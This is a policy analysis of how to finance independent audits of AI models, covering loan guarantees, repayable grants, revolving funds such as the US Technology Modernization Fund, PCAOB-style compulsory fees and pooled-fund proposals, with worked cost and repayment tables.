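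The guarantee costs the government less than the direct loan, partly because the bank bears a quarter of the losses and the developer pays a commercial interest rate. The SBA's fees cover its expected losses because it expects only about 7% of its 7(a) loans to default. With a 20% default rate and no recoveries, the government would have to charge an upfront fee of about 20% to break even.

The bank could still lose $175,000 if the audit stopped the release and the developer failed, so it should not help choose the auditor or set the audit's scope. It needs proof that the auditor finished the work, but it doesn't need to read the report.

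Guarantees also work poorly for very small loans, because checking a borrower costs almost as much for a small loan as for a large one. After the SBA restored stricter checks, 7(a) approvals fell 30% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to Coleman Report's *Main Street Monday*. A government shutdown explains part of the fall, but approvals were still down 25% excluding the month it affected. The trade publication says that full checks on a $150,000 loan cost more than they are worth to the bank. A bank might consider lending for a $700,000 audit, which is larger than the average 7(a) loan of about $535,000, but it would be less likely to lend for an $87,000 return visit to check a model update.

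### Grants that become debts

A developer repays a repayable grant only if its product earns money. The sponsor pays the auditor, and the developer might then pay the sponsor 2% of the audited model's sales until it has repaid an agreed amount. This suits a developer that cannot predict its income, but the public takes on more risk.

If 60% of audited models earned enough to repay, the sponsor would need about $1.17 million from each success to recover an average of $700,000 per model, before accounting for the years it waited. Developers confident of success would look for a cheaper loan, leaving the sponsor with those who had more doubts. If the sponsor asked successful developers for only $700,000, it would recover at most 60% of its money.

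A housing programme gives some idea of the cost of flexible repayment. The White House lists two kinds of "surplus cash loan" for energy-saving repairs to apartment buildings. The loans' names suggest that owners repay from 25% or 50% of the cash left over each year. In 2026 the expected public cost was 45% of the loan for the 25% version and 35% for the 50% version. Buildings produce much steadier income than AI start-ups, so an audit programme with similar terms might lose more.

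A grant repayable only on success may also be budgeted differently from a loan. The Federal Credit Reform Act covers direct loans under contracts that require repayment, so an agency might have to count the full $700,000 grant as spending at the start, even though it expected some of the money back. The Energy Department could not use this design for its research grants without a change in the law.

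### How repayment rules affect the audit

The repayment rule determines who loses money when an audit stops a release. Suppose a developer would earn $7.64 million a year with the new model, or half that from older products alone. The developer stays in business either way, and the lender discounts its payments at 4%.

| Repayment rule | Lender collects if the model is released | Lender collects if it is not | Lender's gain from release |
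|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | $680,000 | $680,000 | $0 |
| Repayment only if the model is released | $680,000 | $0 | $680,000 |
| 2% of the developer's total revenue for five years | $680,000 | $340,000 | $340,000 |

The lender has the largest stake in a favourable audit when the developer repays the loan only if the model is released. If the $680,000 were not repaid, officials would have to explain the loss to the legislature, even though the money would not have gone to them personally, and a programme that relends its repayments would have less for its next borrowers. If the same officials approve auditors, they have a reason to prefer lenient ones. They might also resist extra tests late in the audit, when a new finding could prevent release and cancel the debt.

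The rule has the opposite effect on the developer. If the auditor finds that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, cancelling the release also cancels the debt, which saves the developer $680,000. A fixed schedule doesn't provide this safety benefit, but the saving is small compared with the income from a successful model, and the rule is expensive. If one audit in five stopped a release and the lender collected 80% of payments from the rest, the public cost would rise from 22% to 38% of the loan. The developer could also avoid repaying by using a dangerous model internally without releasing it.

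With a fixed schedule, the developer owes the same amount after a bad report as after a good one, so the lender has no direct stake in the result. But a developer that has lost its expected income still has to pay $152,800 a year, and it may release the model anyway or try to persuade the auditor to soften the report. The lender also stays neutral only if the developer survives. If cancelling the release raised the chance of complete default from 10% to 60%, the lender's expected collection would fall from about $612,000 to $272,000. It would then have as much to gain from a release as the lender in the table that takes 2% of total revenue.

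Taking a share of the developer's total revenue makes payments easier after a bad report, because they fall when income falls. It also prevents the developer from escaping the debt by relabelling the audited model as a different product. But revenue-based repayment works only for a company with other income. A start-up whose only product is the audited model would pay nothing if it cancelled the release, just as it would if repayment depended on release.

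A fixed repayment schedule with a pause seems the best compromise for most borrowers. If a developer stopped a release because of an audit report, it could wait two more years before its first payment while interest continued at 3%. This would add only about $10,000 to the expected public cost, provided the developer remained as likely to repay. The lender should grant the pause automatically when a developer cancels or postpones a release on the auditor's advice, so that neither side has to bargain over the report's wording. A body other than the lender should choose the auditor, because the lender has a stake in the borrower's survival under any repayment rule.

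### Lending to auditors

A loan to an auditor pays for staff, secure computers and new tests before the auditor has clients. Repayment depends on the auditor winning enough work, whereas repayment of a loan to a developer may depend on the result of a single audit report.

The ten-person auditor that needed $2.6 million for its first nine months could borrow that amount over five years at 3%, with repayments of about $568,000 a year. If it completed four reference audits a year, each would have to cover about $142,000 of that. This is roughly 14% of the $1.05 million fee it would need to charge to cover the time its staff spend between contracts. With only two audits a year, the share would be 27%.

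These loans suit equipment such as servers better than salaries, because a lender can resell equipment. They are also safer when the auditor has signed contracts. The Energy Department uses a simpler review for projects with an agreed buyer, according to GAO. An auditor preparing for the Illinois requirement could apply with contracts from developers that will need audits from 2028, and its first repayment could be due after those audits begin. A government could also sign the contracts itself, which might persuade a bank to lend without a guarantee.

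A for-profit auditor that met the SBA's ordinary rules could already seek a guaranteed bank loan, since $2.6 million is well within the $5 million limit. With a 75% guarantee, the initial fee in fiscal 2026 would be 3.5% of the first $1 million guaranteed and 3.75% of the rest, or about $71,000. The SBA expects to lose nothing overall on such loans, but its estimate reflects a wide mix of small businesses, most of them less risky than an auditor with four or five possible customers.

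Debt gives an auditor another reason to please its clients. An auditor with a $568,000 payment due will find it harder to insist on a critical finding if a developer that provides half its income threatens to leave. A grant for the same $2.6 million would cost the public more but leave the auditor better able to withstand losing a client. Public loans to auditors therefore work best where someone other than the developer assigns the work.

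### Default experience in two American programmes

By law the 7(a) programme must cover its own costs, which it normally does with fees from lenders. From fiscal 2023 the agency waived or reduced many of these fees and let banks apply looser standards to small loans. Defaults and delinquencies roughly doubled, and by 2024 the programme had a negative cash flow of about $397 million, the first in 13 years, according to SBA (2025). The agency's new leadership blamed its predecessors for both changes. The lost fees would have hurt the programme's finances even without more defaults, so the shortfall does not show how much damage the looser standards did. The risk for a lender to AI companies is that politicians will cut fees to help a favoured industry while still saying that the programme covers its own costs.

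Collecting after a default also takes competent staff. SBA OIG (2026) reported in August that the SBA had missed the legal deadline to challenge banks' guarantee claims on 13 loans worth about $5.4 million.

The Energy Department's loans have lost less money than their reputation suggests. By 30 September 2025 the department had paid out $49.0 billion and recorded $1.03 billion in actual and estimated losses, or 2.1%, according to its *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary*. That rate makes the programme look better than it should, because about half of the total value of its loans and guarantees dated from the last three months of 2024, and those borrowers had had little time to fail.

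GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015) covered 34 loans and guarantees worth about $28 billion. Borrowers had defaulted on five of them, at an estimated cost of $807 million. Despite these defaults, the expected cost of the whole portfolio had fallen to $2.2 billion from an initial estimate of $4.5 billion. But GAO found that the Department of Energy was still building its monitoring system while it paid out money and borrowers defaulted. A public lender for AI audits should have staff in place to monitor its loans before it makes any.

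Averages also reveal little about whether small borrowers can use a programme. According to Utility Dive, the Energy Department's loan programme for Native American tribes issued one guarantee and no loans in about seven years, partly because reviews cost applicants so much. A lender that made AI start-ups pay for a lengthy technical review before lending them $700,000 could likewise expect to make few or no loans.

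The people who approve loans need to be independent too. The Energy Department's inspector general found that 20% of the loan-office employees it examined had conflicts of interest or appeared to, according to E&E News' *DOE loan office not following ethics rules*. AI testing is a much smaller field than energy, so a public lender for AI audits would have even more trouble finding experts with no ties to applicants.

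### Which borrowers a loan can help

Public loans do little for developers with ample cash. Borrowing $700,000 at 3% instead of 4% would save about $19,500 over five years, too little to matter to a company as rich as Anthropic. Cheap credit also would not shorten the delay an audit causes or weaken the company's control over its auditor.

A poorer developer may have no reason to borrow if most of the benefit goes to other people. The developer in the earlier worked example would lose $2.7 million by buying an audit, mainly because of the delay. An interest-free loan for the $700,000 fee would be worth about $77,000 to it, so it would still lose about $2.6 million. If officials persuaded it to borrow anyway, they would weaken a fragile company to protect the public. If developers ought to pay for checking the risks they create, that is a reason to require the audit rather than offer a voluntary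 loan, which this developer would decline.

Lending works when an audit is worth its price to a developer that lacks the cash. In the earlier example of 100 small developers, 30 would buy a $700,000 audit without help. Now suppose that ten of those 30 cannot raise the money. Lending only to those ten would cost the public about $1.56 million, or $155,600 for each extra audit. If screening failed to exclude the 20 that have the cash and all 30 borrowed, the cost would be $4.67 million, or $467,000 for each extra audit, although those 20 would probably repay more reliably than the calculation assumes. Even then, an extra audit would cost less than the $650,000 it cost with a 50% grant. But the loans would add only ten audits, because an audit is worth less than its price to the other 70 developers.

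A legal requirement for audits could change that calculation. If a state extended mandatory audits to developers below Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, small companies would have to pay the whole fee before earning anything from a new model. A loan would let them spread the cost over five years, and the law would stop them from skipping the audit. Some would still be unable to repay, and the state would have to decide whether to give them grants or accept that they could not afford to release the model.

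## Revolving funds that lend the same money again

A revolving fund lends repayments to new borrowers, whereas repayments on ordinary public loans usually go back to the treasury. One grant of starting capital can therefore pay for audits over many years. No government appears to run such a fund for independent AI audits. The nearest case is a US fund for government computer systems, which in 2024 put $10 million into AI evaluation at NIST, the parent agency of the US testing centre.

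### How much capital survives each cycle

A sponsor supplies the starting capital. The fund lends it, collects repayments with interest, writes off what borrowers fail to repay, pays its own staff and lends whatever is left. The share of capital that survives one cycle is:

Surviving share = (1 − loss rate) × (1 + interest) − running costs

Suppose a fund starts with $20 million and lends $700,000 for each reference audit. Over a whole cycle it loses 10% of what it is owed, earns 3% interest and spends 5% of its capital on running costs. The surviving share is 0.90 × 1.03 − 0.05, or 87.7%. The fund therefore lends $20 million in the first round, $17.5 million in the second and $15.4 million in the third. For starting capital K and surviving share s, all the rounds together add up to:

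Lifetime lending = K + Ks + Ks² + … = K ÷ (1 − s)

Here that comes to about $163 million, enough for 232 audits. The same $20 million in one-off grants would pay for 28.

| Assumptions | Capital surviving each cycle | Lifetime lending | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% losses, 3% interest, 5% running costs | 87.7% | $163 million | 232 |
| Losses rise to 40% | 56.8% | $46 million | 66 |
| Losses fall to 2% | 95.9% | $493 million | 703 |
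| 10% losses, but interest of 3% a year | 93.3% | $296 million | About 420 |
| 10% losses, interest of 3% a year and three full-time staff | 72.0% | $71 million | 102 |

The last two rows matter because the formula counts interest and costs over the whole life of a loan. A borrower who repays in five yearly instalments at an annual rate of 3% pays about 9% interest in total, so the first row's 3% is equivalent to only about 1% a year. But the first row assumes very low running costs. Its 5% of $20 million is $1 million per cycle, or $200,000 a year, which would pay for little more than half an employee at IFP's rate of $350,000. Three employees would cost 26% of the capital every five years.

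With 10% losses and 5% running costs, the fund could preserve its capital by charging about 5.4% a year. With three employees, it would need to charge about 12.5%, and a rate that high might drive away the safest borrowers.

### How much arrives within ten years

The fund would take decades to finance most of its lifetime total of 232 audits. If it collects all of one round's repayments before it lends again, five-year loans allow two rounds in ten years. The first pays for 28 audits and the second for 25. The fund would not reach half its lifetime total until the sixth round, which starts 25 years after it opens, and would take 85 years to reach nine-tenths.

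The fund can lend more over the same period by relending each instalment as soon as it arrives. The table assumes that the surviving 87.7% comes back evenly over five years.

| Use of the $20 million | Audits at the start | Audits in first five years | Audits in first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off grants | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Fund that waits for full repayment | 28 | 28 | 53 |
| Fund that relends each instalment | 28 | 54 | 89 |

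Even the faster fund finances fewer than two-fifths of its lifetime audits in the first decade. Later audits may be just as valuable, since they will examine newer and perhaps more dangerous models, but they come too late for the models that developers release in the meantime. They may also cost more. If the price of an audit rose by 5% a year, the $17.5 million in the second round would buy 19 audits instead of 25.

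A national government can avoid the delay by borrowing. Under federal credit rules, an agency needs budget money only for the expected loss on a loan, and it borrows the rest from the Treasury. With 10% losses and interest of 3% a year, that loss would be about $87,600 per audit, so $20 million would support 228 loans immediately, excluding administrative costs. A revolving fund makes more sense for a sponsor that cannot borrow cheaply, such as a charity, or one that doubts whether future legislatures will keep paying.

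The number of auditors limits both designs. If auditors can complete only 15 reference audits a year in total, even the first 28 loans will take almost two years to use.

### The $10 million for AI evaluation at NIST

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to help federal agencies replace ageing computer systems. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, runs the fund. In July 2024, GSA announced $10 million for the US testing centre, then named the US AI Safety Institute, to build evaluation tools, test models and their safeguards, and do related research (*Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, 2024).

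The Technology Modernization Fund had transferred all $10 million by April 2026, according to its *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. NIST had legally committed about $6.2 million of it. The project's "repayment status" was 20%.

That figure may mean that NIST had repaid less than $2 million. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Our investments* defines repayment status as the share of the total expected repayment that an agency has sent back, and an agency may owe less than it received. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that from February 2024 the fund required new borrowers to repay at least half, unless both GSA and the White House budget office approved an exception. Without an exception, NIST must repay between $5 million and $10 million in total and had repaid between $1 million and $2 million. One-fifth is also the share an agency would have repaid after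 the first of five equal yearly instalments.

Under the general terms in the Technology Modernization Fund's *Funding & repayment* (2025), a written agreement legally obliges an agency to repay the money it receives. The first instalment is due within 12 months of a transfer, or sooner if the project finishes early, and the last is due within five years unless the budget office allows longer. The agency can repay from any account that supports its information technology, but it cannot plan to repay by asking Congress for a larger budget. It owes the money even if the project saves nothing, though payment depends on Congress funding the agency. If the agency fails to pay, the budget office mediates.

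NIST is a very different borrower from an AI developer. It is a government agency repaying another part of the government from its own budget, so its repayments don't depend on a model selling well. Its first repayment is almost no evidence of whether a start-up would repay a loan for an audit.

Repaying the award in five equal instalments would take between $1 million and $2 million a year, or 10% to 20% of the testing centre's regular $10 million budget, although NIST could take the money from elsewhere. In FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, Representative Haley Stevens called the award a "one-time grant" and said that AI safety needed steady funding from Congress. IFP calls it a loan, which is closer to the terms. To the extent that NIST has to repay the award, it is spending some of its future budget early.

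In December 2025, the fund approved $28.4 million for a second project that partly concerns AI testing. The borrower, again a government agency, is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons. One of the project's three parts will build computing systems for developing AI models and testing them for nuclear security. The other two deal with wildfires and radiation emergencies.

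### Whether the fund can still make awards

The Technology Modernization Fund can make new awards only while Congress authorises it to. That authority lapsed on 12 December 2025, which froze nearly $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September*. Congress later renewed it until 30 September 2026, and a temporary spending law then extended it to 11 December (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

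At the start of December 2026 the fund could therefore still make awards, but only for a few more days unless Congress acted. ExecutiveGov's *Technology Modernization Fund Invests $83M in 4 IT Projects* reported four new awards in October, with more planned. The White House budget office was preparing for another temporary spending law that would last until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). A bill to renew the fund until 2032 has got as far as a House committee, which approved it 42–0. The bill would also make agencies repay in full and cover administrative fees, according to FedScoop's *Bills to fund TMF, overhaul IT procurement move forward in House*.

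Agencies keep repaying when the fund's authority lapses, but the fund cannot lend the money again. Posilkin (2026), the fund's acting director, argues that longer authority would let it work as a "true revolving fund". An audit fund would need permanent authority even more, because a developer ready to release a model won't wait several weeks for Congress to renew the fund's authority.

### Fresh capital and the government's repayment record

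The Technology Modernization Fund has grown mainly because Congress gave it more money. It received $100 million in 2018, $25 million in each of the next three years, and then $1 billion from the 2021 pandemic relief law. Congress added $50 million in 2023 and took back $100 million in 2024. It provided $5 million for 2026, and both chambers' spending committees have proposed the same for 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

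After subtracting the money taken back in 2024, those amounts come to about $1.13 billion. By November 2026, more than eight years after its first awards, the fund had invested slightly more than $1.1 billion in 74 projects, which is roughly its original capital once. A budget schedule in OpenOMB's *Technology Modernization Fund*, apparently for fiscal 2026, lists $76 million in anticipated collections. The fund's average award up to June 2025 was about $15 million, so collections on that scale would support only about five awards a year.

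Many of the projects were not expected to pay for themselves. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2023) found that 13 of 37 projects had saved nothing and were not expected to. By June 2025, agencies expected no savings from 37 of 68 projects, though these might still improve security or public services. Agencies expected another 24 to save a total of $1.06 billion, but all the projects together had saved only $13.5 million so far, nearly all of it from those 24. The slow start did not surprise GAO, because agencies expected most of the savings in 2027 or later. GSA objected that these figures leave out future costs that agencies avoided.

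The finished projects give more reason for doubt, because four of the six that expected savings and had enough time to show them missed their targets or were not on track. The Department of Housing and Urban Development spent $13.9 million moving an old system to new computers and expected to save $48.2 million, but it saved nothing compared with its earlier costs. A private borrower might have defaulted after that result, but a federal department can repay from the rest of its budget, so the fund can survive poor forecasts.

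Even government borrowers can shut down. The fund closed two projects at the US Agency for International Development after the government wound down the agency's work. It lists each at 50% of the expected repayment.

Repayment terms have also been hard to settle. According to the fund's guidance, requiring full repayment had discouraged agencies from proposing some kinds of projects. FedScoop reported that in 2021 the government began to allow partial repayment of 25% to 100%, and "minimal" repayment below 25%. GAO decided in 2022 that the law permitted this. The 50% minimum followed in 2024, and in May 2025 GSA said it would give priority to projects that could repay in full.

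For a revolving fund, letting borrowers keep half the money has the same effect as losing half of it. If a fund charges no interest, spends 2% of its capital on running costs and requires borrowers to repay only 50%, 48% of the capital survives each cycle. Every dollar of starting capital supports $1.92 of lending in total. This may be a sensible way to pay for useful projects, but the fund will need regular new money.

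Running costs are also a concern for a fund that makes small loans. The Technology Modernization Fund's office spent $21.2 million between October 2018 and December 2024 but had collected only about $2.3 million in fees from agencies. GSA stopped charging fees on new projects after the $1 billion arrived in 2021. The office's spending averages about $312,000 for each of its 68 projects, which is 2% of an average award but would be 45% of a $700,000 audit loan. An audit lender would need a far simpler process, with standard contracts and little monitoring after the auditor delivers the report.

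### Why water funds last

American states run revolving funds for sewage treatment and drinking water under federal laws from 1987 and 1996. Federal grants provide most of the starting capital, and states normally add 20% of the grant amount. Towns and water companies borrow at low interest to build treatment plants and pipes, and often repay the loans over 20 or 30 years.

These funds have lasted because their borrowers have rarely defaulted. Households need water every month and usually have only one supplier, so a town can raise its charges if a project costs more than it expected. Some states also sell bonds backed by the repayments they expect, which lets them lend more now instead of waiting decades for borrowers to repay.

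Congress has also kept adding capital to the water funds. They have needed it partly because low interest rates and forgiven loans for poor communities leave them less money to lend again. So even these funds still depend on legislatures despite their low losses, although reliable repayments let them lend much more from each new grant.

### What an audit fund would have

A fund that lent to small AI developers would lack the water funds' most important advantage, which is that their borrowers have reliable income. A start-up may depend on a single model, its customers can switch to a rival, and it could lose the income it needs to repay the loan after a bad audit report. If one round of loans lost 40%, the $20 million fund would shrink to $11.4 million, and every later round would be about 35% smaller than if that round had lost 10%.

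To stay at $20 million despite those losses, the fund would need new capital of about $500,000 a year with 10% losses or $1.7 million with 40%. Even the higher amount is about $302,000 per audit, less than half of what a grant for the audit would cost. These are modest sums for a government, but a legislature may not provide them reliably. Congress gave the Technology Modernization Fund $1 billion in one year and took money back three years later. A sponsor could set aside enough at the start to cover several years of expected losses, but the first round would then fund fewer audits.

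A fund that lent only to companies with plenty of cash might keep its capital for decades but pay for hardly any extra audits. Sponsors should therefore judge a fund by how many audits happen only because of its loans, as well as by how much money is repaid.

Auditors with signed contracts would be better borrowers because they could repay the fund from several clients' fees, whether or not any one model is released.

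The Technology Modernization Fund's design could suit shared equipment. One agency, the "managing partner", borrows to build a service, charges other agencies to use it and repays the fund from those charges. A public evaluator or university could similarly borrow $4 million to develop a test and charge auditors $100,000 per use. Eight uses a year would repay the principal in five years. But if the test became too easy for new models after two years, each use would have to bring in $250,000 to repay the loan. Secure rooms and networks should stay useful for longer than tests, so they suit a five-year loan better.

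## Fees and pooled funds that split the cost

A revolving fund needs a sponsor to supply its capital and usually to add more later. A compulsory fee instead raises money from developers every year, under public rules. If the fee goes into a pooled fund, a separate administrator can hire the auditors, so developers pay for audits without choosing the auditors.

No government appears to run a pooled fund for AI audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, has pointed out the possible conflict of interest in auditors' contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A pooled fund would end those contracts, but someone would still have to set the yearly budget, decide what each developer owes, hold the money and assign the work.

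### How listed companies pay for audit oversight

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has charged companies a compulsory fee since 2003. Congress created this nonprofit corporation after the energy company Enron collapsed, to oversee the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets.

The board draws up a budget each year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, must approve both the budget and the total fee. By law, the fee cannot exceed the board's recoverable expenses. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the board sent the SEC an outline of its 2026 budget in March 2025, and the SEC approved the budget ten months later, on 22 January 2026, after the budget year had begun. An AI fund on that timetable would have to set its budget before developers knew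 what they would release, so it would need a reserve for extra audits.

Ho reports in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* that the 2026 budget was $362.1 million and the fee was $306.0 million. Public companies owed $280.3 million of the fee, and brokers and dealers owed the rest. The PCAOB divides the companies' share in proportion to their average market value in the previous year, so the largest companies owe most of it. Ordinary companies worth $75 million or less generally owe nothing, while a company with 1% of the total market value would owe about $2.8 million. In 2003, nearly 62% of companies owed $1,000 or less, and the largest 1,000 owed about 87% of the total, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Notifies Public Companies What Oversight Will Cost*.

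Payment is due within 30 days, and late payers owe interest at 6% a year. An auditor generally may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while its fee is overdue, according to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company that thinks its bill is wrong has 60 days to appeal, and the ban doesn't apply while the appeal is pending.

The ban works because a listed company needs its audit. It would backfire with an AI developer that wants to avoid an audit, because the developer could get the audit cancelled by refusing to pay. An AI law would work better if it fined the developer, or blocked the release until the developer paid, and let the auditor continue using money from the reserve.

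The PCAOB's fee pays for inspecting auditors and setting standards, but companies still hire and pay their own auditors. People who answered a government consultation on AI suggested a similar board to train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and settle conflicts of interest, according to NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024). Such a board could catch poor work, but developers would still hire and pay their own auditors unless the board also assigned them.

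The compulsory AI fees already in American law have the same limit. Illinois will charge large frontier developers for the state's own costs, and New York will do something similar under its *RAISE Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law covers frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). They will pay pro rata assessments to fund a new oversight office, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The office will be part of the New York State Department of Financial Services, which says it gets all its funding from the companies it regulates. New York will therefore soon be able to bill AI developers, and its legislature could add the cost of audits to these assessments.

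### Three proposals for AI

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a voluntary fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, based on the top companies' capital spending at the time, which ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would recruit the founding members and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. Philanthropists could also contribute.

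An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the auditors, who would have to meet its minimum requirements, such as red-teaming experience and good security. After a set period, an auditor would have to stop auditing a given developer, as British rules require for listed companies' auditors. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which auditors can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund would have trouble imposing these penalties, because a company could leave the fund.

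They base their approach on TÜV, the German safety inspection system. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. But a brewer stood to lose his own brewery in an explosion, so he had a stronger reason to pay for inspections than an AI developer whose model would mostly harm outsiders.

A fund set up by competitors also raises antitrust concerns. To address these, Koivula and Tlaie propose having an independent nonprofit run it. That should help if the nonprofit keeps each developer's release dates and audit findings from the others, and if members cannot use the fund to agree on delays or shut out a rival. A fee set by law carries less risk because developers don't have to agree on anything.

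In a September 2026 paper for the Federation of American Scientists, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them and assign them to audits. An opt-in fee on developers would finance the system, which is partly meant to give new auditors a dependable market.

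Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors under federal supervision because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent and less expert. That is a fair worry about public evaluators, but it also applies to the clearinghouse, because an administration that could replace the clearinghouse's leaders could influence which auditor examined which model.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that the law would require developers to pay into in advance. One body would decide which auditors qualified as IVOs. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign the audits and pay for them. Developers and auditors could not help govern the administrator, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. Fees would depend on the expected work, including how many model families a developer has and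 how much they change, and would be set on a sliding scale by company size.

The administrator would divide the money among five accounts: audits, a protected reserve, shared methods and new auditors, public reporting, and administration. The reserve would pay for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and neither the developers nor the original auditor could veto its use.

Auditors would bid for each audit by submitting a work plan. The administrator would reject bids that fell short on methods, expertise, security or staffing, and compare prices only among the rest. If several auditors qualified, it would rotate the work among them or choose competitively. A committee whose members served fixed terms would supervise the selection. A developer could object to the choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in the auditor's qualifications.

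The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the auditor finished collecting data, delivered evidence that others could inspect, and submitted the final assessment. The auditor would have to use certified staff and either follow its approved plan or justify any changes. It would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding extra faults.

Bidding for every audit could take too long, as the EU's slow tender suggests. The administrator could instead hold one competition a year to choose a panel of auditors at agreed prices, then assign one of them when a model is ready.

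| | Koivula and Tlaie | Federation of American Scientists | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
| Must developers join? | No | No | Yes, by law |
| Fee | 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI | Opt-in industry fee | Sliding scale that reflects the expected work |
| Who runs the fund? | Independent nonprofit | Federal clearinghouse | Separately governed administrator |
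| Who assigns auditors? | The fund, with rotation | The clearinghouse | The administrator, after bids |

Kalkar and colleagues explain most fully how to assign and pay auditors, but their fund needs legislation and several bodies that do not yet exist. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they work in a field that would benefit from the money. Koivula and Tlaie's fund could start soonest because it needs only the companies' consent.

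In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), proposes making verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

### Extra reviews that a regulator orders

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require an outside expert, called a "skilled person", to review a financial firm. Either the FCA or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The firm loses its choice of reviewer only when the FCA appoints one.

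A regulator could use the same power when new evidence suggested that an AI model was more dangerous than its audit had found. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar panel for additional assessments, with an independent body approving the scope and cost. This would be much simpler than a pooled fund because it would need no yearly budget and no formula for dividing the cost. But it would usually start only after a problem had been found, and it would provide no money for shared tests.

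### A yearly bill for forty audits

Suppose a pooled fund pays for 40 reference audits a year, 30 for large developers and 10 for small ones. At $700,000 each, the audits cost $28 million. Shared work adds 20%, or $5.6 million, for a total of $33.6 million. Large developers pay for their own audits, the public pays for the small developers' audits, and large developers and the public split the cost of the shared work equally.

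| Item | Public pays | Large developers pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 audits of large developers | $0 | $21.0 million | $21.0 million |
| 10 audits of small developers | $7.0 million | $0 | $7.0 million |
| Shared work | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Total | $9.8 million | $23.8 million | $33.6 million |

The large developers' entire bill of $23.8 million would be about 0.006% of their combined annual capital spending, assuming that spending is $400 billion. At half that amount, the share would still be only 0.012%. Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX's AI business will cost about $37 billion a year at full capacity. The $23.8 million would be 0.064% of that, or less than six hours of computing.

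Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05% would raise $200 million from the same $400 billion. That is more than eight times the large developers' bill. It would pay for about 285 reference audits, far more than today's auditors could carry out. Even 40 audits would need about 90 specialists, each spending two-thirds of the year on paid work. The fund could start at a much lower rate and increase it as the number of auditors grew.

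Fees may also need to cover auditors' time between contracts. If that raised the fee to $1.05 million per audit, the large developers would pay $35.7 million in total, or about 0.009% of their assumed capital spending. A fund could avoid some of this extra cost by spreading audits over the year, which individual developers have no reason to do.

The 20% for shared work looks too low. The table below divides the $33.6 million among Kalkar and colleagues' five accounts, with illustrative amounts.

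| Account | Illustrative use | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 40 reference audits | $28.0 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeating four audits | $2.8 million |
| Administration | Five employees at IFP's rate | $1.75 million |
| Shared methods and new auditors | What remains after the other accounts | $0.8 million |
| Public reporting | Publishing combined findings | $0.25 million |

At $0.8 million a year, the fund would take five years to pay for one $4 million test, which might by then be too easy for new models. Doubling the shared work to 40% would leave $6.4 million a year for methods and new auditors. It would also raise the public's bill to $12.6 million and the large developers' to $26.6 million, less than 0.007% of the assumed capital spending.

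The US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry have long jointly funded the Health Effects Institute, which supports research on air pollution. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. The institute is a good precedent for funding shared tests but a weaker one for audits, because a study of how exhaust fumes affect the lungs doesn't determine whether a particular manufacturer can sell its new car.

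Developers could pass the fee on to customers. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has said the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax" on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Kalkar and colleagues say developers, not end users, should bear the cost of audits, but a law cannot guarantee this because developers set their own prices.

Even if Anthropic paid the whole $23.8 million itself and passed all of it on to customers, a $20 subscription would rise by only about 1.5 cents, assuming the company's revenue continued at its rate in the first half of 2026. A fixed yearly fee also doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives a developer less reason to raise prices than a charge on each sale would.

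### Dividing the bill among large developers

If five developers share the $23.8 million, they could each pay in proportion to their capital spending. Alternatively, each could pay $700,000 for every audit of its own models, plus a share, proportional to its capital spending, of the $2.8 million for shared work.

| Developer | Capital spending | Audits | Fee by size | Fee by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
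| A | $160 billion | 8 | $9.52 million | $6.72 million |
| B | $100 billion | 7 | $5.95 million | $5.60 million |
| C | $80 billion | 6 | $4.76 million | $4.76 million |
| D | $40 billion | 5 | $2.38 million | $3.78 million |
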